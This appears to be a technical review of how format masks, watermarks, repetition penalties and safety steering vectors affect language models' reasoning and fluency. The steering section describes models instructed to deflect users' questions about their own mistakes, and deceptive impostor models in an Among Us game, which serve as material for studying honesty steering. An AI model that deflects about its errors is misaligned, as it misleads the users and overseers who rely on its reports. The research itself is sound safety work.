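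Adding room for reasoning can lower scores. In *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, Schall and de Melo (2025) put a "thinking" field before the answer field in a reading-comprehension test. Scores fell for all eleven models, in one case from 63.2% to 36.8%. This may be because the answers were short passages the models could copy from the text, which took little reasoning. The standard version of the test also had a 64-token limit. If that limit still applied, a long explanation could have used it up before the answer began.

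### When a mask can't lower accuracy

Nguyen and colleagues, in their paper on constrained decoding, prove that under certain conditions a mask never hurts. Suppose the model has finished its reasoning and is about to write the final answer. Let P(Y) be the probability that it writes the correct answer Y in the required format. With the mask, the probability is

P_mask(Y) = P(Y) / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … )

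Each Z is a sum of probabilities, so it cannot exceed 1. If the mask allows the correct answer, dividing by the Zs therefore never lowers that answer's probability. It raises the probability whenever the mask removes a token that the model might have chosen at some step of the answer.

The proof is about expected accuracy under sampling, but a similar argument applies to greedy decoding, which most of the experiments used. If a model would write a correct, valid answer without the mask, every token in that answer is both allowed and the most probable, so the mask does not change the answer.

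The proof has two important limits. It assumes that the reasoning is the same with and without the mask, so it doesn't cover a mask that applies while the model is still working out the answer. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that masking the reasoning itself could help or harm. Also, a right answer in the wrong format counts as wrong in the proof.

The AB/BA example shows why the scoring rule matters. Suppose BA is the right answer. The mask raises its probability from 36% to 40%, as the proof requires, but it also raises the probability of the wrong answer, AB, from 6% to 60%. Every answer is then valid, but 60% are wrong. Without the mask, 86% of the valid answers are right, and the software can detect the invalid ones and try again.

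*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) gives a real example where the conclusion depends on the scoring. Three models with under 2 billion parameters attempted two-step arithmetic problems, either with a prompt asking for JSON or with a mask that allowed only the answer.

| Scoring rule | JSON requested | Answer-only mask |
|---|---|---|
| Count right answers in any format | 32.2% | 5.3% |
| Count only right answers that the software can use | 3.3% | 5.3% |

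The mask helped slightly when replies with broken formats counted as failures, but it cut the number of correct solutions by more than four-fifths when format was ignored. Only a third of the unmasked replies followed the schema, so the mask was forcing models into a format they usually did not produce on their own.

Nguyen and colleagues' experiments use the strict rule, which rejects a correct record if the model puts it inside a Markdown code block, although many programs would accept it. In one experiment, Gemma 2 9B scored 0% on GSM8K when asked for JSON and 86.7% with a mask. Only 0.2% of its unmasked replies parsed. The 87-point gain therefore shows that the mask made the output parseable, but not that the model reasoned any better.

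Masks can improve accuracy when they encode something about the answer. On the last-letter test, Llama 3 8B scored 53.6% when it reasoned freely and then wrote a JSON answer. Enforcing JSON alone did not change the score, but also requiring exactly four letters raised it to 71.0%. In a typical case, the model reasoned fluently and correctly listed the last letters of "Selina Tasha Jarrod Maddy" as a, a, d and y, but miscopied them into its answer as "aaday". With the four-letter mask, it wrote "aady".

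In every setting where the prompt and required format were the same, masks that combined a format with a rule about the answer did at least as well as no mask. This supports Lee and colleagues' view that the prompt is the larger problem. It is weaker evidence about how masks affect reasoning, because the strict scoring can hide any harm to the reasoning steps. For example, Llama 3 8B scored 2.0% on the last-letter test when it had to reason inside a JSON record under a mask, against 71.0% when it reasoned freely first. Nguyen and colleagues attribute gaps like this to the prompt, but the two conditions also differed in when the mask began. The unmasked JSON condition is not a usable baseline because it scored 0%.

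### When the mask does the damage

Another of Ray's experiments gives the clearest case of well-formed but wrong output. Qwen2.5 1.5B had to turn meeting requests into calendar entries. Every entry was valid JSON with or without the mask, but the share of correct entries fell from 91.5% without the mask to 48.0% with it. When one request asked for a 30-minute meeting with Leo, the masked model produced a valid entry for 180 minutes.

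The share of valid records alone would not have revealed these errors. The pattern is close to the one this inquiry is testing, except that it involves filling in a form more than reasoning in several steps. Of the 104 wrong entries under the mask, 102 were wrong only in the duration. Ray doesn't identify the cause, but an error this concentrated looks more like a clash between the mask and one field than a general loss of ability. The effect also varied by model. In Ray's main experiment, SmolLM2 1.7B gave more correct answers with the mask than without it.

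An experiment by Nguyen and colleagues shows more directly how a mask can harm an answer. They prompted four small Qwen models to classify film reviews as "Positive" or "Negative". When a mask allowed only those two words, accuracy hardly changed. When it banned both and allowed ten others, such as "Good", "Impressive" and "Disappointing", accuracy fell by between 5.6 and 9.2 points. The prompt was the same throughout, so the mask caused the drop. The ten allowed words could still convey the right classification, but the mask blocked the words the models would otherwise have used.

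Schall and de Melo found a more extreme version of this mismatch when they applied a JSON mask to reading-comprehension questions but left the prompt in its free-text form. The base version of Mistral 7B, which was not trained to follow instructions, scored 4.6%. With the same mask and a prompt that described the JSON, it scored 71.5%. Mistral's instruction-tuned version lost only about 3 points without the matching prompt.

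Their main comparison is harder to interpret because the prompts were adapted to each condition, so the results combine the effects of the prompt and the mask. The scoring also accepted any reply that contained the correct phrase, which favours wordier free-text answers. All six instruction-trained models did worse under the mask, by between 2.4 and 11.3 points. According to the paper's abstract, base models often benefit, but only two of the five did on this test. Llama 3 8B rose from 42.5% to 59.6%, for instance, while OLMo 7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, fell from 72.0% to 38.0%.

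Schall and de Melo suggest that masks force models away from their most likely wording and into lower-probability choices. In cases where only the masked answer was wrong, its first token tended to have a lower probability. But the researchers selected these cases because the masked answer was wrong. The low probability may have caused the errors, or it may just be common wherever a model makes an error. Testing this would require comparing correct masked answers with incorrect ones.

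Masks for computer code can cause similar problems if they reject valid programs along with invalid ones. According to *Language Models Need Some Space* (2026), overly strict rules can make models much worse at writing code that does what the user asked. A mask on code restricts the solution itself as well as its presentation, so it may block a token in the only solution the model would have found.

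### Small and large models

Many of the largest losses come from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, but Lee and colleagues also found average losses in open-weight models of up to 32 billion parameters, so size alone doesn't explain the losses. The most detailed evidence on larger models comes from *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on eight tasks in the data formats JSON, XML and YAML. They varied both the format and the wording of the instructions, and used statistical tests to work out which of the two affected the answers.

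They report that the format had no causal effect in 43 of 48 scenarios. These were 24 combinations of task and format, and they counted each one at two thresholds for statistical significance. At the stricter threshold of 5%, the format had an effect in 2 of the 24, and chance alone would produce about one. The effects were not all harmful. JSON lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 96.5% on an object-tracking task, but YAML raised it from 94.0% to 97.7% on the last-letter task.

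The experiments found no effect, but they could have missed small losses of the kind that Lee and colleagues measured. GPT-4o scored above 94% on three of the eight tasks when answering in free text, which left little room to detect an improvement, and the GSM8K test used only 200 questions. The main experiments also requested the format in the prompt without enforcing it with a mask, so they measure only the harm from asking for a format.

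Yuan and colleagues found effects in 7 of 24 combinations for small models, which also sometimes failed to produce the format. OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it replies, was consistently unaffected. That fits the results for the open-weight models, where the same format request did much less harm once the model had worked out its answer in hidden reasoning.

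## What happens to reasoning when token scores are biased?

Biasing token scores can sharply reduce a model's accuracy, and often makes its prose worse too. The damage depends on the scheme, its strength and the model. Watermarks are a cleaner test of this than format masks because they need no change to the prompt. They favour tokens regardless of meaning, act on nearly every token, and have a strength that engineers set as a number. Repetition penalties, another common bias, act only on tokens already in the text, which is a problem for mathematics and code because a correct solution has to repeat its symbols.

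### The green-list rule

For each new token, the watermark from Kirchenbauer and colleagues works as follows:

1. The software puts the previous token through a hash function, which turns it into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input. In the private version, the hash also uses a secret key and can cover several earlier tokens.
2. That number determines a random split of the vocabulary into a green list, which holds a fraction γ of the tokens, and a red list, which holds the rest.
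3. The software adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token, then draws a token as usual.

Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens without running the model. For a text of T tokens, G of them green, the test statistic is

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

With γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, 200-token continuations of news articles contained 159.5 green tokens on average. Ordinary text would contain about 100, so z is about 8.4. Ordinary text has about a 3 in 100,000 chance of a z above 4.

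The bias barely affects near-certain tokens. It also does no harm on average when all tokens are equally likely, because a green token is then as good as a red one. Perplexity rises most between these extremes, when some tokens are more likely than others but none is nearly certain.

The rule therefore spares tokens that the model is sure of. But as Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Watermarking Quality for LLMs via Contextual Generation States Awareness*, a model may be unsure of the critical tokens when a problem is near the limit of its ability.

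### Watermarks that preserve the distribution

Other watermarks use the key to replace the random draw and leave the probabilities alone. In Gumbel-max, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed, a keyed function of the last few tokens gives every candidate v a number R(v) between 0 and 1. The software then picks the token with the largest value of

R(v)^(1/p(v))

Suppose "large" has a probability of 0.6 and "big" has 0.4, and the key gives them the numbers 0.5 and 0.7. Their scores are 0.5^(1/0.6) ≈ 0.32 and 0.7^(1/0.4) ≈ 0.41, so "big" is chosen. With another key "large" might be chosen, and over all keys it is chosen exactly 60% of the time. This is because the token with the largest score also has the smallest value of −ln R(v)/p(v), where R(v) is the number the key gives token v and p(v) is the token's probability. This value behaves like the waiting time for an event that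 occurs at rate p(v). Among several independent events of this kind, the chance that a given one happens first is its share of the total rate, which is p(v) because the probabilities sum to 1.

The guarantee holds for one token at a time and on average over keys, but a company may use the same key for all its text. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) explains that when the same few tokens recur, the keyed numbers recur too, which can make the model repeat itself in a loop. One remedy is to use ordinary sampling whenever a context repeats.

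SynthID, the watermark Google uses in its Gemini models, chooses each token through a knockout tournament among candidates, with matches decided by scores computed from a secret key. With two candidates per match, it preserves the model's token distribution on average. Larger matches make the watermark easier to detect but bias the distribution.

### Accuracy can fall while perplexity stays flat

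Yang and colleagues tested three watermarks on two sizes of Llama 2 and Vicuna, open-weight models from 2023. The models reasoned step by step on GSM8K and the sociology questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The table gives accuracy with a green-list watermark at a weaker and a stronger setting.

| Model | GSM8K: none | Weaker | Stronger | MMLU: none | Weaker | Stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
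| Llama 2 13B | 27.6% | 20.7% | 17.5% | 71.1% | 57.0% | 45.0% |
| Vicuna 13B | 30.8% | 24.0% | 16.5% | 63.2% | 58.2% | 41.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 15.0% | 11.4% | 8.6% | 53.7% | 48.4% | 34.6% |
| Vicuna 7B | 20.6% | 14.4% | 9.4% | 62.2% | 54.7% | 44.1% |

On GSM8K, the stronger watermark reduced accuracy by between 37% and 55% of its original value. In both model families, the 7B model lost a larger share of its accuracy than the 13B model. Accuracy also fell on the sociology questions, which test recall more than calculation.

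The researchers then used Llama 2 13B to measure the perplexity of Vicuna 7B's GSM8K solutions. They found no significant difference in perplexity between watermarked and ordinary solutions, although their accuracy clearly differed.

This is close to the suspected pattern, but the evidence that fluency survived is thin. It rests on perplexity alone, with no human ratings of the prose. The difference in perplexity was not significant but may still be real, and in other experiments perplexity rises steadily as the watermark gets stronger.

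The set-up may also exaggerate the loss of accuracy. Solutions were limited to 200 tokens, which may have cut off some of the wordier watermarked ones. The unwatermarked solutions used greedy decoding, but one of the three watermarks, a relative of Gumbel-max, samples from several candidates. Its measured losses therefore include any accuracy lost by switching from greedy decoding to sampling. This second problem doesn't affect the green-list figures in the table.

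### Right answers with flawed reasoning

In *Marking the Wrong Symptoms*, Rieff, Staab and colleagues (2026) looked for damage that accuracy scores miss, such as flawed reasoning behind correct medical answers. They tested five watermarks on 18 models, seven of which also accept images. They used 2,000 MedQA questions, which come from US medical licensing exams, and 2,000 questions with images such as X-rays.

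The design meets most of the conditions for a fair comparison. Each model answered the same questions with and without the watermark, using the same prompt and random seed. For the detailed audit, the researchers aimed for the weakest setting at which the detector caught at least 99% of watermarked answers at a 1% false-alarm rate.

Google's Gemini 3 Flash then checked the answers for problems such as invented drugs, misused terms, misspellings and contradictions, with no indication of which answers had a watermark. A physician annotated 650 outputs to test Gemini's assessments. Their agreement was 0.75 on invented terms but only 0.42 on misused terms, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the counts of misused terms are less reliable.

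For most combinations of model and watermark, accuracy stayed within the margin of error, but the quality of the reasoning often changed by more than that. The results below are for Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter Microsoft model, on MedQA. DipMark uses the key to shuffle the vocabulary and preserves the distribution on average. PPL favours keyed tokens as far as a fixed limit on perplexity allows.

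| Watermark | Accuracy | Right answer with a flaw | Invented terms per 100 questions | Misspelled terms per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 11.4% | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| DipMark | 80.5% | 15.0% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Green list | 80.7% | 20.9% | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Gumbel-max, biased version | 78.9% | 17.9% | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| SynthID, biased version | 78.2% | 26.3% | 6.9 | 10.7 |
| PPL | 72.8% | 21.0% | 4.1 | 69.7 |

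With SynthID, accuracy fell by 3.2 points, and the rate of correct answers with at least one flaw more than doubled. DipMark did the least damage, but the comparison favors it because the researchers tested it only in its unbiased form, in which the detector flagged 60% of Phi-4's answers.

Some errors leave the text fluent. One watermarked answer said that benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, increase the "duration" of the opening of certain channels in nerve cells. The correct word is "frequency"; a different class of drugs increases the duration. A reader without medical training would not notice the mistake.

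Other errors are visible in the wording, such as "meningritis" and "plutonium channels" (for potassium channels). Under PPL, Llama 3.1 70B lost only 1.8 points of accuracy but made 89 more spelling errors per 100 questions. Perplexity was a poor guide to damage in either the answers or the prose. It rose with intervention strength in every model, but under the green-list watermark it rose clearly in Gemma 3 12B with no loss of accuracy.

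The two watermarks also differed in how harm grew with strength. Without a watermark, about 12% of Phi-4's answers contained a confident error. With the green-list watermark, that share rose smoothly from 14% when the detector caught 6% of answers to 22% when it caught nearly all. With SynthID, it stayed near 14% until the detector caught 84% of answers, then jumped to 19% at 97% detection and 25% at 99%.

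Rieff and colleagues think the watermark does the most harm at tokens where the model commits to a clinical interpretation. To test this, they gave models partly written answers to three questions. When the opening favoured a wrong diagnosis, the unwatermarked model tended to recover, while the watermarked model more often followed the opening, and accuracy dropped by 14 to 25 points. Three questions are too few to show how common this is.

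### Marking the reasoning or only the answer

Researchers can separate the effects in models that reason in a hidden trace, because the software can watermark either the whole output or only the visible answer. Rieff and colleagues compared the two on MedQA with a green-list watermark. These are the results at δ = 5, the strongest setting. The first three models are versions of DeepSeek's R1.

| Model | No watermark | Answer only | Whole output | Extra length, whole output |
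|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 Llama 8B | 59.2% | 58.9% | 57.2% | 69% |
| R1 Qwen 32B | 83.6% | 81.5% | 82.1% | 56% |
| R1 Llama 70B | 92.3% | 90.8% | 89.8% | 45% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 94.6% | 94.1% | 77.1% | 36% |

Marking the whole output made the reasoning less efficient and the terminology less precise in all four models. Marking only the answer left the judge's ratings unchanged, although two models lost about 2 points of accuracy, perhaps partly by chance. This fits the evidence that format requests did much less harm once the model had reasoned freely.

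The extra length came largely from circular reasoning. In one trace, the model kept rechecking a calcium level it had already found to be normal. The sentences are readable, but such repetition makes the text less fluent as well as poorly reasoned.

Qwen's 17-point loss, the most striking figure in the table, comes from a stronger setting (δ = 5) than detection required. At δ = 3, the detector already caught 99% of Qwen's answers, and accuracy was 94.0%. The 10,000-token output limit may also have cut off some of the longer traces at δ = 5.

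### TextSeal

Sander and colleagues at Meta found that the TextSeal watermark did almost no harm in the same model, Qwen 3.5 27B. TextSeal is a version of Gumbel-max that switches at random between two keys, which makes the output more varied. The researchers ran the model with reasoning enabled, using five random seeds without the watermark and five keys with it.

The model scored 95.9% on GSM8K without the watermark and 95.6% with it, or 95.9% with it if the software used ordinary sampling for repeated contexts. A loss would be easier to detect on the harder AIME problems, where the model scored 41.0% without the watermark and 40.6% or 40.8% with it. All these differences are within the variation between runs.

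In initial single runs, accuracy on code fell slightly, mostly because programs were missing a standard library import. Repeated runs didn't confirm a drop. The prose didn't get noticeably worse either. Human raters compared 6,000 pairs of answers and judged 79% to be ties. In the remaining pairs, they preferred the watermarked answer 50.9% of the time.

In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the average reasoning trace grew from 207 to 240 tokens with TextSeal. The researchers attribute this to sampling variation, but traces grew in all five languages tested, so TextSeal may cause a weaker form of the lengthening seen in the medical study.

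### Why the results differ

The strength of the bias explains much of the difference between these studies' results. TextSeal favours no token on average, and Sander and colleagues describe the watermark as mild at the temperature used for the repeated tests. The medical study made most watermarks strong enough for the detector to catch nearly all watermarked text. It also measured accuracy at weaker settings. Its MedQA results for SynthID show how much watermark strength affects accuracy, with detection rates in parentheses.

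| Model | No watermark | SynthID, unbiased | SynthID, strongest setting reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 68.2% | 69.5% (91%) | 68.8% (100%) |
| Phi-4 14B | 81.5% | 81.2% (48%) | 79.3% (99%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.8% | 71.7% (86%) | 48.4% (100%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.0% | 89.8% (38%) | 90.3% (93%) |
| OpenBioLLM 70B | 73.8% | 75.9% (23%) | 59.2% (93%) |
| UltraMedical 70B | 86.6% | 87.0% (67%) | 63.1% (99%) |

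In the unbiased setting, no model lost more than 1.2 points, which agrees with the TextSeal results. At the strongest setting, three models lost between 14 and 25 points. The figure for Llama 3.1 8B is uncertain because the paper's separate audit gives a loss of only 2 points for the same model and watermark.

A watermark that preserves the distribution on average across keys can still hurt performance with a particular key. With one key, Llama 3.1 8B lost 4.3 points under unbiased Gumbel-max and 5.6 under DipMark.

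Cai, Ding and Tao (2025), in *Entropy-Guided Watermarking for LLMs*, report a much larger loss from a scheme of this kind, which cut Llama 3.1 8B's GSM8K accuracy by 63.9% of its original value. Their own scheme cut it by only 4.3%. It leaves the text unmarked at first, adds up 1 − p for each chosen token, where p is the token's probability, and starts watermarking once the total passes a threshold.

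Keyed randomness is probably not the main cause of the large loss. In another test of the new scheme, two keyed sampling methods scored 22.3% and 19.4% on GSM8K, compared with 22.5% for ordinary random sampling. The main experiments used top-p sampling, so if the older scheme drew from the unfiltered distribution, some of its loss would come from dropping that filter.

Cai and colleagues also had GPT-4 rate watermarked prose. With their scheme, ratings for four small models fell by 12% to 14%, while accuracy on GSM8K fell by 3% to 10%. Ratings fell more than accuracy, which is the reverse of the suspected pattern, but the two scales aren't directly comparable, and short mathematical solutions may contain too few uncertain choices for much watermarking.

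Size offers some protection, but it doesn't explain the differences between the three 70B models. They may differ in how sharply they prefer particular tokens. Deng, Seif and Xie (2026), in *Watermarkability*, derive the bias needed to raise the green list's total probability from M to a target τ:

δ = ln(τ/(1 − τ)) − ln(M/(1 − M))

Raising the green tokens' combined probability to 90% takes a bias (δ) of 2.2 if they start at 50%, but 5.1 if they start at 5%. The second case moves the model further from its original token probabilities. Across 12 combinations of model and watermark, the average distortion needed to reach a target correlated strongly (0.93) with the rise in perplexity. The paper doesn't test reasoning, but its argument implies that δ alone isn't enough to determine how much harm a watermark does.

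### Repetition penalties

A standard repetition penalty lowers the logit of every token already in the text. It divides positive logits by a constant such as 1.2 and multiplies negative ones by the same constant. At 1.2, a logit of 20 falls by 3.3 and a logit of 5 falls by 0.8. The penalty can therefore reduce a token's logit most when the model assigns that token its highest probability. A green-list watermark instead adds the same amount to the logit of every favoured token.

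*Rethinking Repetition Problems of LLMs in Code Generation* (2025) explains why penalizing repeated tokens is a problem for programs, which have to reuse symbols such as "=", "(" and "[". In *Code Copycat Conundrum* (2025), a repetition penalty of 1.2 cut a measure of repetition in a small DeepSeek coding model from 29.1 to 0.5, but it also cut the share of programs that passed their tests on the first attempt from 18.5% to 0.2%.

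A larger model or a milder penalty can avoid the damage. Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, asked Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model, to write a program in the language Rust. With a penalty of 1.30, 22 of 30 attempts ran to the length limit with increasingly broken syntax. After using the correct command "writeln!" several times, the model switched to "writable!", which doesn't exist. A penalty of 1.15 did no harm in these tests, and the 31B version still worked at 1.30.

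The higher penalty damaged the small model's prose in the same way, changing the stock phrase "I cannot help with that" to "I cannot help with thus". Prose also has to reuse common words, so a strong penalty can break grammar as well as code.

Mathematics and open-ended writing did respond differently in *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (2024). Accuracy on GSM8K was highest at a repetition penalty of 0.9, which encourages repetition, and fell as the penalty rose. The paper suggests that this is because solutions to word problems have to repeat the numbers and conditions in the question. On AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended answers, a penalty of 1.2 slightly improved the results. These findings support the suspected pattern, but they come from different tasks, and AlpacaEval measures the overall quality of answers. In *DoLa* (2023), a penalty also lowered GSM8K accuracy with ordinary decoding,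 though it helped the paper's new decoding method.

Frequency penalties grow each time a token occurs, so they cause particular trouble in long reasoning traces. At a setting of 0.3, a comma that has occurred 100 times has its logit lowered by 30, which divides its odds against an unused token by about 10 trillion. In *Lempel-Ziv Penalty*, Ginart, Kodali and colleagues (2025) give an example in which QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model from Alibaba, ended up producing gibberish while trying to solve a competition problem. As common tokens became unavailable, the model repeated one token until its penalty grew too large, then moved on to repeating another.

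## Do safety steering vectors cost reasoning before they cost fluency?

Safety steering vectors can impair reasoning before they impair fluency, but only in some models and over a limited range of strengths. In one experiment, steering a 70-billion-parameter model towards honesty lowered its score on a knowledge test by 16 points, while a judge model still rated its replies as coherent. Applying the same vector in a different way lowered the score by about 3 points. Very strong steering makes models produce gibberish, and their benchmark scores collapse too.

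### Building a vector from contrasting examples

The most common recipe, contrastive activation addition, needs some examples that show a behaviour and others that show its opposite. Researchers run the model on both sets, record its activations at one layer, and subtract one average from the other. For N pairs of examples with activations aᵢ⁺ and aᵢ⁻, the steering vector is

s = (1/N) Σ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻)

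During generation, the software adds αs to the activations at that layer. A negative α pushes the model towards the opposite behaviour.

For a refusal vector, the examples contrast requests that the model refuses with requests that it answers. An honesty vector takes more care, because the two sets of examples should differ only in honesty. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) used 50 scenarios in which the model has made a mistake, such as missing a security hole in a code review, and the affected user asks about it. Each scenario had two sets of instructions, identical except for a closing line that told the model either to report truthfully or to deflect. The model replied to each, and the researchers averaged its activations over the reply. They then trained a simple classifier to tell honest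 replies from dishonest ones, and used the direction it learned as the steering vector. This direction was close to the difference between the average honest and average dishonest activations, but the classifier also gives a boundary between the two.

A steering vector that works on average can have no effect on some inputs and the opposite effect on others (Braun, 2025, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*). An engineer might respond by raising the steering strength α, but high values can degrade the text.

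### Where and when the vector acts

Steering tends to work best near the middle of the network. Herbster and colleagues got their best honesty results at layer 26 of 80 in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and at layer 32 of 64 in Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B.

The software can add the vector at every token, only at the tokens the model generates, or only at the last token. When Llama was instructed to deflect, it scored 24 out of 100 for honesty. Steering only the generated tokens raised this to 38–42, depending on the method, and steering the prompt as well raised it to 62–77. The researchers suggest that steering the prompt weakens the dishonest instruction before the model starts writing.

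A refusal vector that is always on also makes the model more likely to refuse harmless requests. Conditional methods try to avoid this by steering only when the input meets a condition. CAST (Bruce W. Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares each input's activations with a stored condition vector and steers only if the two are similar enough. *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Valentino, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces K-CAST, which replaces the single condition vector with many stored examples. K-CAST finds the examples most similar to the input and chooses the steering direction by majority vote.

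Herbster and colleagues make the decision separately for each token. They measure how far the token's activation lies along the honesty direction, a number ρ, and compare it with the classifier's boundary m. They tested three methods:

- Uniform steering adds the same vector to every token.
- Target steering leaves tokens above the boundary alone and moves every token below it to a fixed point t on the honest side, a shift of t − ρ.
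- Mirror steering also leaves tokens above the boundary alone, but shifts those below it by 2α(m − ρ), so the shift grows with the distance from the boundary.

Suppose the boundary is at 0 and the target at 5. Target steering moves a clearly dishonest token at −4 by 9 units, and mirror steering with α = 1 moves it by 8. For a borderline token at −0.1, target steering shifts it by 5.1 units and mirror steering by 0.2. The two methods therefore differ most on borderline tokens, which need little correction.

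### Honesty steering in Llama-3.3-70B

For each method, the researchers chose a working strength and measured its side effects. A judge model gave the honesty and coherence scores below, on a scale of 0 to 100. MMLU is a multiple-choice knowledge test, and MT-Bench is a set of 80 conversations, which a judge model also scores.

| Steering | Honesty | Coherence | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
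| None, honest instructions | 93 | 95 | 82.2% (no such instructions) | Baseline |
| None, dishonest instructions | 24 | 94 | – | – |
| Uniform | 75 | 89 | About 69% | Below baseline |
| Target | 77 | 87 | 65.8% | Below baseline |
| Mirror | 62 | 89 | 78.9% | Close to baseline |

Target steering lowered coherence by 8 points and MMLU by 16 points, or 8% and 20% of their original scores. Uniform steering produced a similar gap, with losses of 6% and about 16%, but mirror steering lowered coherence by 6% and MMLU by only 4%.

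Herbster and colleagues chose the settings that gave the most honesty while keeping coherence at 90% or more of its normal level. This rule limited the loss of fluency in advance but set no limit on the drop in MMLU score.

The coherence and MMLU scores also come from different inputs. The judge rated coherence on replies to questions about the model's mistakes, which the model had been instructed to deflect, while MMLU consists of ordinary exam questions. MT-Bench's prompts are closer to MMLU's, and target and uniform steering lowered conversation quality there too. But MT-Bench scores reflect correctness as well as style, so we can't tell from them whether the prose got worse.

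Mirror steering's advantage may come partly from steering less, since it reached a lower honesty score than the other two methods. The difference was smaller on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. The unsteered model scored 53.6% on MASK, compared with 77.1% for uniform steering, 81.2% for target steering and 75.5% for mirror steering.

The researchers attribute the 16-point MMLU loss to the position of the boundary. In Llama, the activations for many ordinary exam questions fall near or below it, so target steering moves them a long way even though the questions contain nothing dishonest. Mirror steering barely moves those near the boundary. In Qwen3.6-27B, target steering changed MMLU by at most about 0.6 points, while coherence fell from 95 to 92. The large MMLU loss therefore seems to result from a badly placed boundary in Llama rather than from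 honesty steering in general.

In a version of the game Among Us, where impostors win by deceiving the other players, steering the impostors towards honesty raised the other players' win rate from 49% to 95% with target steering and to 80% with mirror steering. Herbster and colleagues attribute this to honesty, on the grounds that neither method measurably harms the model's abilities. But target steering with the same vector had lowered this model's MMLU score by 16 points, so the impostors may also have played worse.

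### Compassion and toxicity

For two other vectors from the same researchers, the side effects depended heavily on the steering method. A compassion vector lowered Llama's MMLU score by about 7 points with uniform steering, 4 with target steering and almost nothing with mirror steering. Coherence was 87, 91 and 95, respectively, compared with 94 without steering. At higher strengths, uniform steering lowered the MMLU score below 25%, the score expected from guessing, and lengthened typical replies from about 360 tokens to about 1,000.

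Steering at working strengths did some damage to the prose in long conversations. Over ten turns of compassion steering, the share of four-word sequences repeated within a reply rose from about 4% to 18% with uniform steering, and coherence declined. Both measures stayed stable with mirror steering.

With the vector against toxicity, the results looked more like fluent text with less substance. Under uniform steering at α = 3, replies scored 90.5 for coherence, compared with 93.5 for the model under normal instructions. On AlpacaEval, which tests open-ended answers, the steered model beat the unsteered one only 6% of the time at the same α, where 50% would mean no loss. Even at α = 1, it won only 37% of the time. Target and mirror steering had win rates between 44% and 53% at every strength tested. The researchers steered layer 26 for the coherence test and layer 29 for AlpacaEval, with different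 prompts, so the AlpacaEval answers may have been much less coherent than a score of 90.5 would imply.

### One steered position or all of them

A test can miss the damage from steering entirely if the vector acts on too few tokens. Bhandari and Wade (2026) encountered this problem in *Steering Under Compression*, a study of four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They scored MMLU in a single pass, using only the model's prediction for the answer after it read each question. They steered only the last position, so the vector acted once per question, and accuracy did not change at any strength they tested. Steering every position instead lowered accuracy from 0.80 to 0.36, not far above the 0.25 expected from guessing.

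The researchers replaced MMLU with GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, as their main test. On GSM8K, the model writes a solution of up to 512 tokens, and the vector acts again at each new token. A single-pass test such as MMLU also produces no prose, so the drop to 0.36 can't be compared with any loss of fluency.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*. They wanted models to follow a supplied document when it contradicts what the models learned in training. To do this, they steered along the directions of chosen features from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a model's activations down into many features, each ideally representing one concept.

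In 2024, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to steer refusal and found that feature steering can lower benchmark scores. Zhang and colleagues attribute such drops partly to redundant features. They compared SPARE, an earlier method that steers many features at once, with their own method, KPI, which steers only a few. The table gives accuracy for Google's Gemma 2 9B, on which KPI used eight features.

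| Test and steered positions | Unsteered | SPARE | KPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, last prompt token | 69.6% | 68.9% | 69.6% |
| GSM8K, last prompt token | 62.6% | 53.0% | 61.0% |
| MMLU, all tokens | 69.6% | 23.0% | 67.1% |

Steering one token with SPARE left MMLU scores almost unchanged but lowered GSM8K scores by 1 to nearly 10 points across the three models tested. This suggests that written-out reasoning is more sensitive to steering than a short answer, even when steering changes only the end of the prompt. This may be because every token of the solution can attend to the altered position. The experiment did not score the solutions for fluency.

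When SPARE steered all tokens, the models stopped writing readable text and produced fragments of web addresses, so the 23% alone does not show a loss of knowledge.

### Equal effect, and the cliff beyond it

Bhandari and Wade also compared models at equal behavioural effect, by measuring each model's GSM8K accuracy at the strength where a sentiment vector had half its maximum effect. In the uncompressed models, steering at this strength lowered accuracy by 2 to 5 points. Compressing the weights to 8 bits did not measurably change this drop, and the result for 4 bits was inconclusive. In Mistral 7B, 4-bit compression alone lowered accuracy by 18 points, far more than steering did.

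The small loss is partly a result of the procedure. If an uncompressed model lost more than 10 points at half the maximum effect, the researchers lowered the level to 40% of the maximum and then to 30%. Most runs passed at half, so this rule probably didn't change the average much, but it would have hidden a large loss at that level.

A second vector, meant to lengthen or shorten reasoning, made replies break down at high strengths. As the steering strength α rose from 0 to 40, the median length of Qwen2.5 7B's replies grew smoothly from 203 to 258 tokens. Above 40, replies began to run on towards the 2,048-token limit, and eventually none ended properly. Steering in the other direction shortened replies by at most 12% to 30%, depending on the model, before they suddenly became empty.

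The safe range of steering strengths differed between models. Mistral 7B had few failures between −4 and 4, and Gemma 2 9B had few between −200 and 200.

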